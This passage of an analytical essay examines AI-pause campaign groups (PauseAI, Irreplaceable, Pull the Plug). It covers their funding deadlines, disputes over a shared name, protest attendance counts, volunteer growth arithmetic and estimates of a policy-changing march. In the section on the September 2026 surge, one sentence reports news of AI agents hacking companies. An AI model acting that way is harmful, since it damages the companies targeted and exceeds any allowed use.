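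PauseAI UK's own campaign relied heavily on the same kind of work. A few capable people moved from a letter to a debate and then to a bill within about six months, which the Gezi protesters could not have done. But the campaign is not evidence that hundreds of volunteers could change tactics together. It would be if the chapter had got constituents to press their own MPs to support the amendment, and some of those MPs had signed it as a result.

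### Money and the October deadline

PauseAI Global, which has groups in more than 15 countries, spent less than $600,000 from 2023 to mid-2026, or about $200,000 a year. Money from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced technology, allowed it to advertise four paid positions in 2025. In its mid-2026 appeal, it warned that its funds would run out in October.

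PauseAI estimated that it needs at least $300,000 a year to survive, enough to keep its executive team and hold two PauseCons. That is 50% more than its average annual spending had been. The paid team that lets PauseAI decide quickly has therefore also made it more expensive to sustain.

Soon after publishing the appeal, PauseAI heard of a donation that it expected to fund another two months, until about December. If the money ran out, it planned to return to a volunteer-led structure. The federation would not disappear. The director in Australia said the chapter there did not depend on central funding and would carry on. But PauseAI Global would lose the staff who now make its decisions, and volunteers would have to divide that work again while their organization was in trouble.

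Its British chapter was short of money too. PauseAI Global paid all of PauseAI UK's costs, about £100,000 a year, until the new federation required chapters to raise their own funds. The central funding was to stop at the end of June 2026, and the chapter had nothing to replace it. In a later appeal, PauseAI UK said it had enough for about three months at its lowest level of spending. Separate budgets can protect chapters from a crisis at the centre, as in Australia, but they leave a chapter that has relied on the centre with little time to find other donors.

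PauseAI UK outlasted both deadlines. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) reports that about 1,000 people came to its London rally on November 21, though Anadolu Agency reported hundreds. At the march in February, PauseAI (2026) had counted just over 300 people, including those who came with Pull the Plug. But a rally can be cheap, so a good turnout is little evidence of how long PauseAI UK or PauseAI Global could keep paying its staff.

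### Disputes over a shared name

PauseAI US has its own leaders and donors. Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026) records a $200,000 grant to the group, published in May. That is at least a third of what PauseAI Global had spent in three years. A donor who confused the two groups might think PauseAI Global did not need help.

The confusion appeared in the discussion of PauseAI Global's own appeal, where one reader was considering a gift to PauseAI US and its development director, Alvaro Cuba, offered to talk. Other readers objected to Holly Elmore, the executive director of PauseAI US, attacking people who work on AI safety by name on social media. One of them also thought PauseAI Global had left out how closely the two organizations were linked in their early days. That reader refused to give money to PauseAI US while Elmore was associated with it, or to PauseAI Global while it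 kept the same name and did not describe those early links accurately.

Cuba defended telling people who join AI companies that doing so is morally wrong, and said PauseAI US's top priority was getting volunteers to meet with congressional offices in their home districts. The reader considering a donation had looked through Elmore's posts and liked much of the content. PauseAI repeated that PauseAI US was a separate organization and promised that Fournes would explain their shared history after returning from leave.

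Keeping the organizations separate lets one confront AI companies' staff while the other tries to look moderate, but the public may credit or blame both for what either does. PauseAI Global can threaten to take the name away from a chapter that breaks its code of conduct, yet it claimed no such power over PauseAI US when readers asked it to object to Elmore's posts. The two have no shared procedure for settling disputes, so critics and staff argued about the posts in public, much as Egyptian activists argued with Wael Ghonim.

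Stop AI broke with one of its co-founders in November 2025 and publicly restated its commitment to nonviolence. In a small group, one founder may hold much of the experience and many of the contacts, so losing them can do lasting damage even if everyone else agrees with the break. A break can also affect groups that had no part in it, because outsiders easily confuse Stop AI, Stop the AI Race and PauseAI. PauseAI plans to disown anyone who advocates violence, and thinks the damage could be catastrophic if it acted too slowly. An executive who can issue a statement the same day is therefore useful, even to members who want more control over other decisions.

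### Which weaknesses come from growing online

Many of these problems could also arise in a small charity that had never used the internet. It might depend on one large donor, quarrel over a founder's behaviour, or do less whenever its organizer was busy. PauseAI UK's London protest in February 2025 was unusually small, which Miller attributed to having put far less work into it than into the others. Any group with too few organizers has this weakness, whether or not its supporters found it online.

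Online growth better explains some other difficulties. People could start chapters in many countries, with their own servers and accounts, before anyone had agreed who owned the name or who could speak for the whole movement. Supporters could join after a quick search, without learning what the others wanted. Offline movements have had similar problems, but they usually had to meet and settle some of these questions before they could spread to a dozen countries.

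A larger budget would help PauseAI with only one of the two kinds of weakness. With about $1 million a year, it plans to hire directors for operations, policy and fundraising and two more regional organizers, partly so that it would never again be "one grant away from closing". These hires would ease the problems of a small, poor group, but they would not give members a way to overrule the executive or settle what PauseAI should do if a government offered less than a pause.

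PauseAI has also grown more slowly than its online origins suggest, so Tufekci's worry about rapid growth applies less to it. PauseAI says it had just over 600 members after two years, whereas the Gezi protests spread across Turkey within days. Its slow start gave it time to write a charter and appoint an executive before the surge of September 2026. Its changes of tactics also came before that surge, so they are weak evidence that it can avoid a tactical freeze afterwards.

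## Whether pause groups can organize fast enough to use a surge of concern

Developing leaders is slow, and pause groups think they may have only a few years before AI becomes too powerful to control. They may not finish training volunteers in time, but if they spend those years gathering crowds instead, few of their supporters may be able to do anything except march. They therefore plan to train a small core now and let an alarming event bring in everyone else, much as the Englers advise.

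Nobody knows how many years the groups have. Foot reported warnings in September 2026 of a 10% chance of human extinction by the end of the decade, about four years away. But Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests whether the company's safety methods work, had put the chance at more than 10% "within the next decade", in a post quoted in Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI · October 20*. That period runs to 2036. A group that needs five years to train enough people would miss the four-year deadline but could still be in time for the later one.

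Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, prefers to measure the remaining time by AI progress instead of years. He expects more capable AI to worry more people into joining, so faster progress would mean faster growth. Recruitment may speed up in this way, but a nervous new volunteer needs the same hours of coaching however fast AI improves. If twice as many people joined in half the time, PauseAI UK would have to train four times as many each month.

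### A lobby or a mass march

PauseAI UK has described two ways it might succeed. In the first, it becomes a lobby with the 10,000 dedicated volunteers it hopes for. The 20 or so in each constituency would meet their MP together, and any politician who took up AI would get a policy document from PauseAI and a stream of messages. After an alarming event, the volunteers would press newspapers to mention a global pause in their coverage, and would protest every day outside Downing Street and wherever the prime minister went until negotiations began.

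In the second, PauseAI UK becomes a mass movement. Its protests keep doubling in size, and local chapters recruit people by giving talks. Then an AI catastrophe that falls short of extinction makes millions fear for their lives. PauseAI UK announces a march, its volunteers share the sign-up page, and a million people come to Westminster. The prime minister has to respond and agrees to open negotiations.

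The lobby would need far more trained people than the march, because anyone who meets an MP has to know the subject and follow up afterwards, while marchers only have to turn up. But the march scenario ends when the prime minister agrees to negotiate, and at Gezi Park the protesters' difficulties began with a similar offer. International talks could last for years, and a crowd that gathered once would have trouble sustaining the pressure. Twenty constituents who already know their MP could sustain it much more easily, which is a good reason for PauseAI UK to continue pursuing both plans.

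In both plans, PauseAI UK relies on advances in AI to frighten people. In its model, each person needs a certain amount of evidence before superhuman AI worries them, and these thresholds form a bell curve. As AI improves, more people reach their threshold. This resembles Granovetter's model of a riot, except that people respond to evidence instead of to how many others have joined. On the rising side of the curve, each further piece of evidence convinces more people than the last, so early growth can look exponential, but after the peak each piece convinces fewer.

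Polls suggest that concern about AI has limited room to spread, at least in the US. In September, 73% of adults told Quinnipiac they were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. If everyone else joined them, that group would grow by only 37%. The share who were very concerned, 38%, could not triple. PauseAI UK wants about 100 times as many volunteers as it had in early 2026, so it would have to grow mostly by getting people who are already worried to act. PauseAI UK accepts much of this and leaves persuasion mainly to other organizations.

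### The September surge

PauseAI UK got a chance to use a surge of concern in September 2026. On September 8, Hubinger posted his estimate, and Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic, accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Within a week, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei had called for slower progress, and OpenAI CEO Sam Altman had warned that people could lose control of the future to AI. News of AI agents hacking companies added to the alarm.

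PauseAI UK protested outside Downing Street about a week after Hubinger's post, which shows that the group could mobilize fast. Foot dates the protest to Tuesday, September 15, and IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) dates it to the next day. Miller told Foot that PauseAI UK had grown fairly steadily for three years, but said of the previous week that "it has all completely changed".

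Foot also reported that tens of thousands of people had signed up in recent days, without saying who had counted them or what they had signed. If the figure is right, at least 20,000 people signed up. In the first half of the year, about 20 volunteers worked regularly behind the scenes at PauseAI UK. According to the Englers, an experienced organizer can mentor a dozen or two newcomers. Even if all 20 volunteers were that experienced, they could have mentored 240 to 480 people, or at most about 2% of those who signed up.

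Most of the others probably did not want a mentor. An old PauseAI roadmap listed roughly one volunteer for every 20 members of its Discord server. At that rate, 20,000 sign-ups would include 1,000 potential volunteers. Ten trainers could train them all in four weekends if they worked in pairs and each session had 50 people. This would be hard but possible if PauseAI UK had the ten trainers ready before September. The PauseCon in London that month had only about 70 to 110 participants, most of whom were already involved.

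September was also a much milder shock than the catastrophe in PauseAI UK's plan. The alarm came largely from what company insiders wrote, which someone who did not trust the companies could dismiss as marketing. A disaster with visible victims might bring in far more people, but the core would be even less able to cope with them unless it had grown by then.

### The October 20 walkout

In the United States, Irreplaceable had begun preparing a protest before the warnings. On September 3, Wise (2026) reported in *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign*, an article on the cryptocurrency news site Protos, that the group was hiring for a student action in October at $2,000 a week. The article is hostile, and Wise questions whether such a campaign can be called grassroots. But paid organizers are normal in unions and election campaigns, and they do not make the students' worries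 less genuine. The pay would be a problem if local groups could not carry on without it.

Irreplaceable's founders were also experienced. According to KQED, they included climate activists and leaders of civil rights organizations and national unions. The group launched in August, and the walkout took place six weeks after Hubinger's post. By then, Irreplaceable had added four partner organizations to the original 18, including Campus Climate Network and New York Communities for Change. PauseAI was not among the 22 partners.

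Many of the local plans came together late. Before the walkout, Irreplaceable still listed 22 sites, 19 of them colleges or universities, with the words "Details coming soon". All 22 had the same sign-up link. Irreplaceable also invited supporters to host their own walkouts. Centola and Macy's work suggests that people may want to hear about a walkout from several friends before they join, and it is hard for students to invite classmates without a time and place to give them.

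KQED reported rallies across 50 cities and college campuses. About two dozen people came to the one outside OpenAI's San Francisco office, roughly as many as came to the Stop the AI Race rally in the city in September. At Purchase, a public college north of New York City, the walkout drew dozens of students from different majors, according to News 12 Westchester's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026). Boston-area students also planned to take part and wanted more public oversight of AI as well as a freeze, according to Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026).

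If each of the 50 sites drew 25 to 75 people, the total would be 1,250 to 3,750. This is a rough guess, because a few big campuses could have raised the total a great deal. The walkout was tiny compared with the second No Kings protest, where organizers counted nearly seven million people. But Irreplaceable was about two months old, and the 50 sites outnumbered the 30 or so local groups that PauseAI US had when it set its targets for 2026.

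How much the walkout strengthened Irreplaceable depends on who ran those sites. If 50 new volunteers each organized one, the group gained 50 people who had led an event. If its partners ran most of them through their existing chapters, Irreplaceable relied mainly on other groups' leaders. Irreplaceable could find out by asking every host to hold a second meeting in November and counting how many did. It would also need to count the petition signers who came, since by the Englers' standard the walkout succeeded only if some of the people it attracted stayed.

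### Irreplaceable's plan to 2030

Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* sets a goal for each year:

| Year | Goal |
|---|---|
| 2026 | Build a base by "bringing millions of people into the fight" |
| 2027 | Bring workers, parents, faith leaders and existing organizations together behind a shared federal programme |
| 2028 | Get politicians to back the group's demands before the election |
| 2029 | Push a new president and Congress to act in their first hundred days |
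| 2030 | Have binding rules in force by January 1 |

This plan is slower than the slogan "Freeze AI Now" suggests. It gives the group more than three years, long enough to develop many leaders. It also aims for what Tufekci calls electoral capacity, because politicians would have to believe the movement could affect their chances in 2028. According to *Freeze AI!* (Lovely, 2026), the organizers' chosen precedent, the nuclear freeze march of about a million people in 1982, came just over two years after the proposal that started that campaign. At the same pace, a movement that began in August 2026 would peak around the 2028 election.

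The first year's goal is the least realistic. Millions of people might sign a petition by the end of 2026, but the October walkout suggests that far fewer would do more than sign. The plan also says that members of Congress who side with the AI companies will face hundreds of angry people at every town hall. Bringing 200 people to one town hall in each of the 435 House districts would take 87,000 people, plus someone in each district who could find out when the meeting was and get them there.

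Irreplaceable's plan does not specify how many local leaders it needs or who will train them. Irreplaceable may intend to rely on its partners, several of which have local groups. That would save years, but a climate group or a nurses' union has its own priorities and could leave if the shared programme stopped serving them. The schedule also leaves little room for delay. If the base is not ready for the 2028 presidential election, Irreplaceable would have to wait for the next one in 2032, after the date by which it wants the rules in force.

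### Three London protests

Growth is easier to judge in London, where campaigners held three large protests in ten months. Pull the Plug, which helped organize the February march, estimated that 500 people attended, while PauseAI counted about 300. Reports of PauseAI's November 21 rally, which the group described as its largest, also differ. Mills reported 1,000 people without giving a source, while Anadolu Agency, an established news agency, reported "hundreds." Both Mills and Socialist Worker reported hundreds at the December 5 march.

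PauseAI UK wanted its next big protest to be at least twice the size of the February march. If 600 or more people came in November, it met that goal without Pull the Plug as a co-organizer. The December march may have been smaller than the November protest, even though Pull the Plug organized it with Extinction Rebellion, a much better-known environmental group.

Unlike most PauseAI protests, the December march drew on local disputes. Socialist Worker reported that 35 people had come by coach from north Devon, where they are fighting a planned data centre near Great Torrington. Hundreds of people had joined public meetings there. One coach from a rural area brought more people than attended the rally outside OpenAI. These residents already knew one another and had something specific to lose, so they needed much less persuading than a stranger who reads about extinction online.

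Pull The Plug also used its sign-up form to begin sorting newcomers. The group asked whether they wanted to march with a particular contingent, such as the trade union or student group, and whether they wanted to plan actions, do outreach or run an event at their university. Volunteers then had a reason to call particular people about particular jobs. The form is useful only if someone makes those calls while the newcomers are still interested.

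### Do the protests double every seven months?

Before the surge, PauseAI UK said that attendance at its protests had been doubling roughly every seven months. At that rate, attendance would have grown from 300 at the February march to about 730 by late November, nine months later. A crowd of 1,000 would be above that trend, but the rate depends heavily on which counts are right. The table shows the doubling time for each pair of counts, using 500 as an example value for "hundreds".

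| People in February | Doubling time if 1,000 came in November | Doubling time if 500 came in November |
|---|---|---|
| 150 (half of PauseAI's count) | 3 months | 5 months |
| 300 (PauseAI's count) | 5 months | 12 months |
| 500 (Pull the Plug's estimate) | 9 months | No growth |

The first row allows for PauseAI having shared the February march. Miller thinks 150 is a bit too low for PauseAI's part, because PauseAI had more sign-ups than Pull the Plug and many marchers supported both. He also warns that all the figures are rough. They are usually the largest number of people present at one time, and the February crowd was too big to see all at once.

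Miller argues that the protests are growing and that the growth is speeding up, but he does not want people to treat the seven months as a precise figure. The evidence for growth is fairly good, since two people came to the first protest in 2023 and hundreds came in 2026. The evidence that growth is speeding up is weaker, because a change of partner, a different counting method or one busy organizer can change the count for a single protest by a factor of two.

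Miller also says that attendance always depends strongly on how much work goes into organizing, and he explains the small February 2025 protest that way. If he is right, part of the growth since 2023 may reflect PauseAI UK's larger staff and more experienced volunteers rather than AI progress. In that case, the group could not count on AI news to keep doubling its crowds if it ran out of money to pay organizers.

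### Why volunteers may grow more slowly than crowds

Trazzi, the filmmaker whose documentary PauseAI UK had shown in Parliament, asked how realistic 10,000 dedicated volunteers were and tried applying the growth rate of the protests to volunteers. PauseAI UK had about 100 people who took part reliably in early 2026. If that number doubled every seven months, it would reach 10,000 in just under four years, in early 2030. Starting from the 20 who regularly helped behind the scenes, it would take just over five years, until 2031.

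Both dates are probably too early, because some volunteers will leave and need replacing. A protest can grow even if nobody from the last one comes back, as long as enough new people see the announcement, but organizing depends on volunteers staying. If PauseAI UK had 100 volunteers and 40 left over seven months, it would need 140 new ones, rather than 100, to reach 200.

The last doubling would be the hardest. To go from 5,000 to 10,000 in seven months, PauseAI UK would have to take in more than 700 new volunteers a month even if nobody left. In mid-2026, the whole PauseAI federation was getting about 200 applications a month and said it could not handle them all. The new volunteers would also need work that mattered, and a constituency group of 20 that meets its MP twice a year may not have enough to do.

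Publicity and partnerships also make crowds larger, but they may add few volunteers. PauseAI UK's protest became much larger in one day when it marched with Pull the Plug, but many of the marchers already had another group to work for. A frightening news story can draw a large crowd without making anyone willing to spend an evening every week phoning strangers.

If recursive organising worked, the number of volunteers could grow faster than crowds. If 100 volunteers and everyone they recruited each brought in and trained one new person every four months, and nobody left, there would be 10,000 volunteers in a little over two years. The September surge could shorten this by supplying people to train. Counting how many volunteers worked five hours in March 2027, and how many of those had joined in September 2026, would give PauseAI UK a much better measure of its progress than a rally in March.

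### The odds of a march that changes policy

Trazzi also estimated the million-person march's chance of success. He gave the protests a 50% chance of continuing to double, an alarming AI event a 10% chance of happening, and the government a 10% chance of responding as PauseAI UK hoped. Multiplying these gives 0.5%. He presented the numbers as very rough and still hoped that PauseAI UK would get funding.

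Miller replied that the last two factors are not independent, because a government is much more likely to act after an alarming event. He put the chance of such an event at about 0.3 and called the chance of a government response to it fairly high. If "fairly high" means 0.6, the result is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.6, or 9%, 18 times Trazzi's estimate.

Suppose an alarming event has a 10% chance of happening, and the government would act 60% of the time after one but only 5% of the time otherwise. Its overall chance of acting is then about 10%, as in Trazzi's estimate, and the chance that the event happens and the government acts is 6%. Multiplying 0.1 by 0.1 gives 1%, which is too low because the government's response depends on the event. If Trazzi already meant his second 0.1 as the chance of a response after an alarming event, his multiplication is correct and the two disagree only about that number.

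The size of the march is a separate problem. Trazzi calculated that if protests kept doubling, about 10,000 people would come by February 2029, his assumed date for AI that outperforms top human experts. To reach a million, the alarming event would have to multiply that crowd by 100. After the September surge, the November rally was only about 1.4 times as large as the seven-month trend predicted, if 1,000 people came. A real catastrophe would surely have a bigger effect, but nobody knows whether the effect would be ten times bigger or a hundred.

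Miller's reply also weakens the case for the march in one respect, because the march may add little if a government is likely to act after a catastrophe anyway. The march matters more if the government would act only under pressure, but then it is also less likely to succeed. In 2003, even millions of marchers did not stop the invasion of Iraq. PauseAI UK's strongest answer is that a frightened government might do something quick and useless, and that an organized movement could push it towards a pause. To do that, the movement would need people who understand the policy and can keep up the pressure after the march.

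Trazzi also asked whether such a protest would happen without PauseAI UK. Miller noted that London had held larger AI protests than any other city since 2023, but acknowledged that there could be many reasons for this. He thought donors should ask how much bigger the protests would be with their money, because PauseAI would continue in some form without it. His observation that attendance depends on organizing effort suggests that paid staff make a difference, but it is based on a handful of protests, most of which he helped organize.
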